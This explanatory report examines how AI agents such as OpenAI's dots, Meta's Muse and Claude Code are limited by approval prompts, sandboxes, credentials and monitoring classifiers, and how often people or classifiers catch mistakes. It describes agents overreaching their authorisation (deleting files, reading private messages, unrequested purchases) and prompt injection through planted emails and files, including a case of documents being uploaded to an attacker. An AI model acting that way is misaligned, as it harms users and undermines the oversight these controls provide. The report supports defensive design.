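A rule's reliability depends partly on how the user words it. "Never email my landlord without asking me" refers to a recipient and an action, so ordinary software could enforce it by comparing addresses. "Ask me before sending anything awkward" needs a model to decide what counts as awkward. Even the first rule can fail if the landlord writes from a second address or the dot messages the landlord's assistant instead. Users who want a dependable limit are better off not letting the dot send email at all, if the product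 allows that, and sending its drafts themselves.

Dots also start work that nobody has requested. In *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, Reynar (2026) reports that when the user isn't working with a dot, it reads the connected apps to look for ways to help. OpenAI calls this proactive research and restricts it to read-only tools. One early tester's dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it once the tester approved. In one of OpenAI's own examples, a dot notices that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request after the user says yes.

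This is a sensible place to draw the line. An unwanted search through old receipts does the user little harm, so by Horvitz's rule the dot can search on a weak guess that the user wants it to, and ask the user only once it has found $300. Reading still carries risks, however. Someone could plant instructions in any email or page that a dot reads, and a tool that only fetches web pages can still leak information, because the address it requests can contain private text. The mailbox also holds messages from friends and colleagues who never agreed to let an AI system read them.

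Some proactive tasks are hard to split into reading and acting. OpenAI also suggests that a dot could spot a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and help rearrange the shifts. Finding the conflict requires only read access, but rearranging the shifts probably means messaging volunteers. Once ten people have heard about a new schedule, the organiser can't restore the old one without contacting them again.

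A Recent Activity list shows the user what the dot has been doing. At launch, the dot's conversation was harder to use as a record because it was one long thread that ChatGPT's search didn't cover, so Voorhees had to scroll back to find things from earlier in the day. The user can also review the dot's work, redirect it or pause it at any time. If the dot is sending forty emails by mistake, pausing it stops the remaining emails but doesn't undo the ones already sent.

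### When an employer sets the limits

Workplace administrators can also set limits. During a preview through November 18, 2026, members of a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace could use dots only if an administrator had enabled them for their role. Since then, dots have been available unless the administrator opts out. Each member can create one personal dot. OpenAI does not offer dots to workspaces that keep their data or run their models in the United Arab Emirates.

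When an administrator is too busy to decide, the company's employees now get dots by default, whereas under the preview they had none. The new default doesn't by itself give a dot access to anyone's files. But hundreds of employees then decide which apps to connect, and they may know less than the administrator about which customer records are confidential.

An employee's dot is also a less clear example of a bounded assistant than a tenant's, because an employer can impose limits that the employee can't change. This may be reasonable, since the files belong to the employer, but it means that "the user" in "the user is in control" can refer to either the employee or the employer.

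Reynar, who writes for a company with its own workplace product, notes that each person's first dot works on that person's behalf. In Reynar's example, a vendor emails a new renewal date, which has to reach whoever will act on it. If the email goes to one employee but a colleague handles renewals, the employee's dot may not tell the colleague, because it serves only that employee. OpenAI also offers specialist dots for organisations. A shared agent could pass the date along, but it would need access to more than one person's information, and its owners would have to agree on who approves its actions.

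### A purchase through ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI's strictest approval step applies to payments. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on November 13, 2026, initially for adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US with an eligible US-issued card. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), the wallet lets agents pay without access to the card details and requires a security check for every purchase. Constantin (2026) sets out the steps in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*.

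Suppose a user who has already added a card to the Wallet, a one-time step, asks a dot to replace a broken kettle. The dot finds a kettle for $45 and proposes to buy it. The user sees the item, the total and the card to be charged, and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. The approval creates a record of what the user allowed the dot to buy. The payment network then issues a token, which stands in for the card and has its own number, security code and expiry date. The dot pays with the token, so neither the dot nor the shop sees the real card details.

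The purchase can still fail at that point. Some websites block agents unintentionally, and a shop's fraud software may decline or cancel a legitimate order because an agent placed it. If the kettle arrives broken, the user has the card's usual protections for eligible disputes, and the shop handles the return as it would for any other customer.

The token keeps the card number away from a careless shop or a deceived agent. The fingerprint makes it hard for the dot to buy something through the Wallet by itself, even if it is confident about the purchase or has read instructions to buy on a web page. This is a much firmer limit than telling the model to ask before spending money, but it covers only purchases made through the Wallet. If the user has also given the dot access to a shop account with a saved card, the dot's other rules have to cover purchases made there.

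A fingerprint also shows only that the right person approved the purchase, not that they read the screen. People use the same gesture to unlock their phones dozens of times a day, and someone in a hurry could easily approve two kettles by mistake. If a fake shop lists the right kettle at an attractive price, the user has to notice that something is wrong with the seller. The approval screen also can't show what the dot failed to find, such as the same kettle for $30 elsewhere.

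Asking every time takes a lot of attention relative to the value of small purchases. With the earlier figures, in which 2% of orders are wrong and a prompt takes 50 cents' worth of attention, a user who catches 90% of mistakes benefits from the prompt only if a wrong order costs more than about $28. For a user who catches 30%, the figure is about $83. By that calculation, asking about the $45 kettle makes sense only for the first user, and asking about a $6 bottle of detergent makes sense for neither. A stricter rule may still be right for a new product, because OpenAI doesn't yet know how often agents will buy the wrong thing or how hard attackers will try to make them do so.

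Users now approve each purchase by OpenAI's agents separately. The company expects that they will eventually "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending, categories or time periods, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). Users would give this standing permission in advance, with biometric checks and records of what they authorised.

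A cap of $50 per purchase would still allow twenty purchases in an afternoon, so a user would also want a cap on the total. If a limit is set by category, such as "groceries", someone has to decide whether that includes wine. A time limit is the easiest of the three for software to enforce, and it also ends permissions the user has forgotten about.

### Muse and the Sentinel

Meta designed Muse on the assumption that someone will eventually deceive it. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta trained the underlying model to follow instructions over long tasks and to be aware of prompt injection, but still expects the model to make mistakes and attackers to target it through the data it reads. Meta's staff had been using Muse since early 2026, giving it access to their inboxes and calendars and letting it run unattended, which Sheasha admits "didn't always work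 out as planned".

Each user gets a virtual machine, a separate Linux computer in Meta's cloud that the user and Muse share. It stores the user's data and the credentials for any service the user connects. The machine has two parts, isolated from each other. Muse works in the first, the runtime cell, which also contains the user's working files and the programs Muse runs. The second holds the security services and more sensitive data.

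Several restrictions separate the cell where Muse's programs run from the security services outside it. On Linux, the root account normally has full control of the computer. Muse's programs can have root powers inside the cell, but outside it they have only the few privileges of an ordinary account. The cell has its own file system and its own virtual network connection. The operating system also blocks some requests from programs in the cell and prevents them from inspecting other running programs or reconfiguring the network. An attacker who took over everything in the cell would still have to break out of it to reach the security services.

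Meta put the main limits on Muse where Muse can't change them. This is important because Muse can change much of its own environment. It can launch groups of subagents, build tools and edit itself. Meta supplies connectors to services such as email, Instagram and Facebook, and Muse can write its own connectors for other services that have a suitable programming interface. A rule stored among Muse's own files would depend on Muse's judgement about whether to edit it.

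Two of those limits are checks on Muse's work. One is a service that runs separate models and classifiers to inspect the main model's inputs and outputs, partly to detect prompt injection. The other is the Sentinel, which Muse can't override. Every interaction between Muse and the outside world goes through it. Muse also never sees the user's real credentials, so it can't take a password and log in from somewhere else.

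The landlord's email might contain a hidden instruction to send the tenant's bank statements to a stranger. The classifiers might detect it when Muse reads the email. If they miss it, the model's training might keep the model from following it. If the model does try to send the statements, the attempt still has to get past the Sentinel. If each of these three defenses misses one attack in ten and their failures are independent, one attack in a thousand succeeds. If the same wording gets past all three, the rate could be closer to one in ten. Attackers look for such wording, so the true rate is probably much higher than one in a thousand.

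An ordinary mistake is harder for this system to catch. Suppose Muse misunderstands the tenant and emails the landlord to accept $1,980 a month. The email goes from the tenant's real account to a familiar address and contains no stolen information. Unless the Sentinel has been told that the tenant wanted to negotiate, it will probably let the email through. Isolation and credential protection reduce the damage a hijacked agent can do, but the tenant is still best placed to judge whether an email says what they want.

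Muse sends limited data out of the private virtual machine to run the model and to report on how the system is working. The connectors also reach physical things, such as the user's car and home, where an undo button helps less. If Muse turns the heating off by mistake, it can turn it back on, but the pipes may already have frozen.

### Comparing the two

In both products, users decide which services to connect. Dots start with nothing connected and ask for connections as tasks require them. Reynar cites an OpenAI figure that their plugins cover over 4,000 apps. Muse can also write its own connectors, so no fixed list covers everything it could reach. To find out what Muse can do, users can check which credentials they have given it, because a new connector to a private account is useless without them.

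In OpenAI's design, the user defines what a dot can do on its own, but the Wallet requires the user's approval for every payment. Meta built Muse's firmest limits into the machine, and they apply whatever the user has allowed. Meta's approach requires less of users who don't want to think about settings. OpenAI's gives more weight to individual preferences, such as a tenant's wish to approve every message to a particular person. Each company also uses some of the other's approach. OpenAI gives each dot a protected workspace, and Meta's design includes controls for the user.

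Dots and Muses both work in the background, but the known restriction on dots is easier for a user to understand. A dot that is looking for ways to help can only read. Sheasha describes a Muse that runs unattended, with the Sentinel between it and the outside world. A user can predict what "read-only" rules out without knowing anything about computers, but would need to know the Sentinel's rules in detail to predict what it will block.

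On the five levels of autonomy, a dot that buys a kettle is at level 4, since the user only approves a finished proposal. When a dot reads through old receipts unasked, the user has even less to do, but this doesn't meet the strict definition of level 5 because the user can still redirect it. A user who discusses a presentation with a dot and sends back corrections is closer to a level 3 consultant. Muse is also at level 4 when it waits for its user before consequential actions, and it approaches level 5 when it runs unattended without waiting.

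The Sentinel doesn't lower that level, because it isn't the user. An agent that sends a hundred emails overnight is just as autonomous if a program inspects each one first, though it may well be safer. A level 5 agent behind a good checker could do less harm than a level 4 agent whose user approves everything.

### What software enforces and what the model decides

The firmest limits in these products hold regardless of what the model understands. A dot can't read a mailbox its user never connected, and Muse can't reveal a password it never receives. A read-only tool has no function for sending, and the Wallet won't pay without the user's approval. Software bugs could still break these limits, but a persuasive email can't give an assistant a permission it lacks.

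Other limits depend entirely on the model's judgment. Only the model can decide whether asking six letting agents about viewings is part of "find me a cheaper flat", or whether the user would object to a joke in an email. A tenant who gives the assistant access to a mailbox has to rely on the model to open the lease and leave the medical letters alone. Most of what people want from an assistant depends on such judgments, so developers can't just replace the Model Spec or the constitution with access controls.

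A separate checker combines a software guarantee with a judgement. Software can guarantee that every action passes through the checker, as Meta does with the Sentinel. But if the checker uses a model to reach its verdict, that verdict is a judgement and can be wrong. "The agent can't override it" describes only the software guarantee. Similarly, with approval prompts, software guarantees that the question appears and a person supplies the judgement.

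Outsiders can see some of these limits much better than others. In the Model Spec, OpenAI promises users transparency about the important rules behind its models' behaviour, but that promise doesn't obviously extend to the programs that check a dot's actions. Meta's account of Muse describes the surrounding software in unusual detail, so that readers can judge "how — and how much — you can trust it in practice". Users can't learn from a set of principles or a system diagram how many bad actions a checker stops or how many good ones it blocks, and those numbers matter most when deciding whether to turn off approval prompts.

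Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some details private, since an attacker who knows a checker's exact rules can write a message that passes them. That reason is weaker for error rates, which are much less useful to an attacker. Meta also pays outsiders who find weaknesses, through a bug bounty that offers up to $300,000 for a valid report, including up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. A bounty can show that a particular attack works, and a long period without payouts would be mildly reassuring. But it provides very little evidence of how often Muse misunderstands an ordinary request, because it doesn't reward reports of mistakes such as accepting the wrong rent.

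## How much authority do users hand over, and how well do they check?

Most of the public data on how people use these controls come from coding agents, which write and run software for programmers. Experienced users let these agents do more without asking. It is much less clear how many of the agents' mistakes those users still catch. In experiments, people miss a large share of them.

### What Claude Code users allow

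Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sources. One is Claude Code, the company's coding agent, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The other is a sample of 998,481 tool calls from products that other companies have built on its models, which Anthropic sees one at a time and can't join into sessions. For privacy reasons, its staff don't read the underlying transcripts, so a Claude model classifies them.

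By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users can also turn on full auto-approve, which runs actions without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for people with about 750 sessions. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from about 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

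The median turn stayed near 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat while the number of users was doubling. Turn length is a rough measure of trust because it also depends on the model's speed and the task's difficulty.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, based partly on its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests that people intervened less because the agent needed less help. But Anthropic's staff know the product unusually well, and a new customer might not do as well with so few interventions.

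### Are experienced users still watching?

Anthropic attributes the two trends to a change in how people supervise. New users who approve every action rarely need to interrupt, because they can reject an action before it runs. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

Interviews with developers make this plausible. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it work and review the result. Someone who has agreed a plan and will read the finished code could sensibly skip the prompts in between. Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stops itself more often than users interrupt it, though Anthropic doesn't know whether it stops at the right moments.

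The less comforting explanation is that many experienced users have stopped checking. The Decoder points out that even they leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, which would be fine if those turns needed no correction. Interruptions are also weaker evidence of vigilance than they seem. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, only 32% were to correct Claude or give it missing technical context. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some came from users who wanted to do the next step themselves. If the same shares apply to experienced users, they correct Claude or add context in only about 3% of turns. Longer turns also leave more time for an interruption, so the rate per turn can rise even if users pay no more attention per minute.

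Some of the change may come from who keeps using the product. The experience data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have been more willing to use auto-approve from the start.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and its results support both explanations. Of those surveyed, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when necessary, but 64% said they often approve at least one type of action, such as running privileged commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. Among developers who review code carefully, the figure was still 61%. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to look less closely at the approval requests they did get, and they showed no sign of compensating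 with other safeguards.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more carelessly. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general, though people have little reason to exaggerate their own carelessness.

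To tell the two explanations apart, a company would need to know how often users stop actions they don't want. It could count the mistakes discovered in auto-approve sessions, check how many the user interrupted in time, and follow the same people as they gain experience. Users who supervise well should interrupt bad turns far more often than good ones. Anthropic's two trends don't show whether users do this, or even whether the people who use auto-approve are the ones who interrupt.

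### What a 93% approval rate means

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic cites the figure when explaining approval fatigue, which is part of the reason it built an automated checker. The figure alone doesn't prove that people click "approve" without thinking.

But we'd expect a high approval rate if most of the agent's proposals are good. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 proposed actions are unwanted, and a careful user and a careless user each approve 93%, refusing 70. The careful user might refuse all 20 unwanted actions, plus 50 harmless ones because they had thought of a better approach. If the careless user refuses 70 at random, they would stop only one or two of the unwanted actions.

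The figure also leaves out actions that run without a prompt. People who use auto-approve see no prompts, and others have set standing permissions for routine commands. The remaining prompts go to more cautious users and probably involve actions that are less routine, which makes 93% a little more worrying than if it covered all actions. The figure still doesn't give the catch rate, r in the earlier formula.

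In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They conclude that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because users may be approving out of fatigue. A tool that turns ten quick approvals into a standing permission could keep allowing actions that the user approved only because they were tired.

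Even an alert user sometimes has too little information to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the prompt displayed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but the script could contain anything. Another 80 reports involved auto-approve, which some users had turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, not because they had come to trust the agent. People rarely file a report when auto-approve works well, so these counts don't show how risky it is.

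### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when something fails. Later researchers described automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without looking for independent evidence. They also found that people monitor a system less closely when it is usually reliable. Users may therefore be less likely to check a reliable agent's work on the rare occasions when it is wrong.

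Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well 36 people who knew some Python checked a coding agent's work. Each participant completed six short tasks with the agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks didn't detect. Although the researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed just 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

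In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but what they did was often too general to help. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the agent's mistake in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

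In a study of 36 people, those who knew Python better caught more mistakes, but those who had used agents more did not. This counts somewhat against the idea that experienced users develop a sense of when to intervene, although a study this small could easily miss a modest effect. A visible failure seemed to help only briefly. Participants caught half of the hidden mistakes in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 out of 11 when a task that went well came in between, and that second figure comes from six people.

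*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment much closer to the work of a personal assistant. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's requests and 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had authorised. The overreach included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

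The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the overreach, but they also refused about 6% of the actions that the day required. They spent roughly eight seconds on each prompt, which is enough time to read a sentence but not to think much about it.

Some of the approved overreach may have been welcome. For example, 88% of people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but few would mind. Excluding that call, the approval rate for overreach falls from 40% to 32%. But 35% approved reading private messages and 35% approved permanently deleting an old timesheet, and these actions are harder to explain as harmless extras.

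Another 35 people first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask" and only 10 were "allow", so they gave away very little authority in advance. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions that the assistant asked them about. In 56 of the cases they were asked about, the participant had said before the simulated day that the assistant should never do that particular thing, yet they approved it in 24 of the 56. People in all of Yan's groups said they felt in control.

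It's hard to know whether real users would do better or worse. Participants couldn't lose real money or privacy, and people probably take more care with their own bank accounts. But a third of the coding tasks contained a hidden mistake, and more than a third of the assistant's actions were overreach. A real assistant would make far fewer mistakes, and its user would have to stay alert for months. Both experiments were also too short to show the fatigue that hundreds of prompts can cause.

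### Who makes the decisions

Users control an agent by deciding what it should do as well as by approving individual actions, and for many tasks the first matters more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

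A programmer who never looks at a command may therefore still have a lot of control over the result. But this division doesn't prevent every mistake. A user who makes the planning decision to tidy up old files, but leaves the agent to choose which ones to delete (an execution decision), can still lose something they needed.

People who know more about a task also hand over more of the work. A novice's prompt led to about five actions, and an expert's to about twelve. Much of that gap reflects differences in the work novices and experts do. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the model and the month, each step up its five-point expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, or about 40% more from novice to expert.

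Experts also succeeded more often. Anthropic found firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of novice sessions and in 28% to 33% of sessions at intermediate level or above. The study rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a smooth session could make its user look more expert. It also leaves out sessions that ran without a person taking part, which are a large share of the total.

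How much authority people give an agent seems to depend more on the person than on the task. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing, planning and security work explained only 2%. This is strange if people are weighing risks, because whether an agent should ask first depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Some of the remaining 70% may come from developers adjusting autonomy differently for the same tasks.

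Surveys about other jobs show that many workers want to stay involved. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 US workers about 844 tasks in 104 occupations. Workers rated each task on the Human Agency Scale, which runs from H1, where the agent does everything, to H5, where the agent can't function without continuous human involvement. The middle level, an equal partnership, was the most common choice in 47 of the occupations. Workers were still positive about automating 46% of the tasks, mostly because it would free up time for more valuable work.

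Shao and colleagues also asked AI experts how much human involvement each task needed. Workers chose a higher level than the experts on 47.5% of tasks, the same level on 26.9% and a lower one on the remaining quarter. The survey asked how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively", so the answers mix what people want with what they thought AI could do, and the gap doesn't necessarily show that workers want more control than they need. The answers date from January to May 2025, and agents have become much more capable since then. Among workers who expressed a worry, the most common was lack of trust in AI's accuracy and reliability, so some of them may now accept less involvement.

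Workers' stated preferences may also differ from what they do once their employer has installed an agent. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) makes this point about preference surveys in general. Yan's participants, for example, wanted the assistant to ask, then approved most of the overreach it asked about.

### From code to email and shopping

Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. Anthropic warns that programmers' habits may not spread to other work. Programmers can test code, compare it with the previous version and fix it before anyone uses it. In law, medicine or finance, checking a result can take as much expertise as producing it.

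Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But sending email is a large part of a personal assistant's job, so the auto-approve figures are a poor guide to how many people should let an assistant send email without approval.

Some personal actions are easier to check than code, though. A tenant can see in a few seconds, without training, whether an email accepts a rent of $1,980. This ease of checking only helps when everything the user needs to know is on the screen.

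Default settings also make products hard to compare. Claude Code starts with approval prompts that users can turn off, whereas dots users define what their agent may do on its own. If many dots users allowed unsupervised work, that could reflect how OpenAI words the choice as much as how far those users trust the agent.

Companies that use agents for other kinds of work seem to give them fairly little autonomy. Pan and colleagues studied 86 deployed systems in 26 domains, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 68% of these systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Nearly three-quarters relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. If those people resemble the participants in the experiments, they miss many mistakes.

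There don't yet seem to be comparable public figures for dots or Muse. In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the limited launch in September would help the company and its users learn how people use dots. On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers and gave those in the US the Wallet, so it should soon know how often a much larger group approves purchases. That approval rate would have the same weakness as the 93% figure. The share of approved purchases that users later return or dispute would be better evidence of whether they had looked at what they were buying.

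## What takes the place of a person's approval when agents work alone?

An agent that works through the night can't wait for its user to answer a question. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started Claude Code at 10 p.m. The agent worked until 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready. Nuro's overnight agents try to raise scores on the company's own tests, so they can measure whether a change helped. Nobody approves their individual steps. Developers of such agents instead rely on limits set beforehand, automated checks during the work, and results that people can inspect and undo.

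### A narrow task in a closed workspace

A well-defined task also defines what the agent may do. In OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a private code repository. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, a proposed change for people to review. It is not allowed to put the change into production, where customers would use it.

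An agent can stay within the limits on each action and still do something outside its task. OpenAI also imagines an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's payment limits, but renewing would commit the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. OpenAI therefore wants a separate approval for any new commitment.

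People may also review a plan more carefully than a single command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans are more debatable than commands, which probably explains part of the gap. Still, if a user will answer only one question a night, it should probably be whether to approve the plan.

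Once the work begins, a sandbox limits what the agent can reach. In the sandbox described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, programs that the agent runs can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved internet servers. Both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out any passwords it found, and without the file limit, it could break out of the sandbox and reach the network anyway. In Anthropic's use, the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions whose effects stayed inside it. Wiesen, an engineer on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, recalls that before Codex had a sandbox for Windows, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or allow everything.

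A sandbox is better at controlling where data goes than what happens to it there. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that needs to reach Anthropic's servers. An outsider reported that a planted file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers. The network filter allowed this because the destination was on its approved list. Anthropic now also checks that each request belongs to the user's own session.

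Limited credentials reduce the damage further. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the real credentials for the code repository stay outside the sandbox, and the agent gets a restricted substitute. A separate program checks that the agent is sending code to the right branch (a parallel version of the project) before attaching the real credential. OpenAI recommends credentials that expire with the task, and warns that stopping an agent does not by itself revoke its authority. A credential the agent has already passed to another service may still work after the agent stops.

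GitHub applies several of these limits to its Copilot cloud agent. The agent can send code to only one branch, and it can't approve or merge its own work. The person who requested the change can't approve it either, so someone else has to review it. If the agent does bad work overnight, people lose only the time it takes to read and reject it. OpenAI's guide uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential thing an agent can finish before another independent decision. This is usually a draft that colleagues can ignore in the case of GitHub's agent, but it's a sent email for a personal assistant that may send email.

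Both companies also keep records. GitHub's agent signs its changes and links each one to its session log. OpenAI (2026) logs user requests to Codex, approvals, tool results and blocked connections, because ordinary security logs show that a file changed but not why. After an alert, another AI agent reads these logs and passes its analysis to the security staff.

### How auto mode judges an action

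Some useful actions have to happen outside the sandbox. Claude Code used to ask its user to approve these by default. Anthropic launched an alternative called auto mode in March 2026 and began making it the default in August.

Auto mode lets harmless actions through, such as reading and searching files. It also allows most edits inside the project folder, because the user can review and reverse them with version control. A second model, the classifier, screens most other actions, including web requests and commands that affect other systems.

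The classifier compares each proposed action with what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action sound reasonable. Its instructions treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion. This is stricter than asking whether an action would help with the task, a test that unauthorised actions would often pass.

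Users can add limits in plain words. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to send code to the shared repository until the user lifts the limit. But according to Anthropic's documentation, the limit exists only in the conversation, and Claude Code may drop it when shortening a long conversation. A limit that must hold all night needs a fixed rule, which ordinary software enforces.

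When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user was available, the original version ended the run. The current version refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. Fewer overnight runs end early as a result, but an agent that has misunderstood its task can now keep trying all night.

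### What the error rates mean

In Anthropic's tests, auto mode wrongly blocked about 40 (0.4%) of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. It also missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases of overreach, which employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode's classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to.

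Fifty-two cases is a small sample. With nine misses, a standard 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only overreach that somebody noticed, and overreach that nobody noticed may be harder for a classifier to detect too.

A user's experience depends on how often the agent tries something dangerous, which these tests don't measure. Suppose 10 in 10,000 actions are dangerous. Auto mode then stops about 8 of them, lets 2 through and blocks 40 harmless actions, so only about one block in six is justified. If just one action in 10,000 is dangerous, about one block in fifty is justified. A false alarm in auto mode usually just makes the agent try another approach, so this ratio is much more tolerable than it would be for an alarm that wakes somebody up.

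Anthropic could have chosen a different balance between the two errors. The classifier starts with a quick yes-or-no filter and reasons at length only about the actions that the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overreach but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. In the example with 10 dangerous actions, using the filter alone would stop about one more of them and block about 850 harmless ones instead of 40. If each needless block costs ten cents in computing and delay, using the filter alone is worthwhile only if a dangerous action does more than about $80 of damage. Deleting a customer database would do far more damage than that, but losing an afternoon's draft might not. The filter alone would also reach the twenty-block limit after about 235 ordinary actions instead of 5,000, so the agent would again be asking its user several times a night.

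OpenAI built a similar check for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions from the company's own use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review examined the other 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of those refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3, so the user answered 3 questions instead of 720. Auto-review caught about 90% of artificial cases of overreach. Trębacz and colleagues caution that it doesn't guarantee security and doesn't examine what the agent does inside the sandbox. The sandbox therefore has to exclude anything the user isn't willing to lose.

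### Is the classifier better than a person?

Anthropic said in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for someone who had turned off all the checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviewed every action. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Careful reviewers seem to be rare, though. In August, Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is much better evidence of approval fatigue than a 93% approval rate, because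 testers should have refused every one of these commands.

The experiment also shows that the testers would have added little to auto mode. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

However, the testers had no code of their own at risk and didn't know the study was about their approvals. People also do better in other settings, as Yan's participants did with email and shopping.

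Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose when to approve actions manually. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure, where a mistake would do the most damage. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if people review actions as well as the classifier does.

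Some of Anthropic's customers also want a person to review messages before they are sent. An engineering manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages, and the Nuro engineer personally checks comments on colleagues' code before they go out. People who are willing to let an agent program all night still want to approve messages, which make up much of a personal assistant's work.

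### A limit that doesn't depend on judgement

A classifier has to judge each action correctly. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) instead limits which powers an agent may have at the same time. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these:

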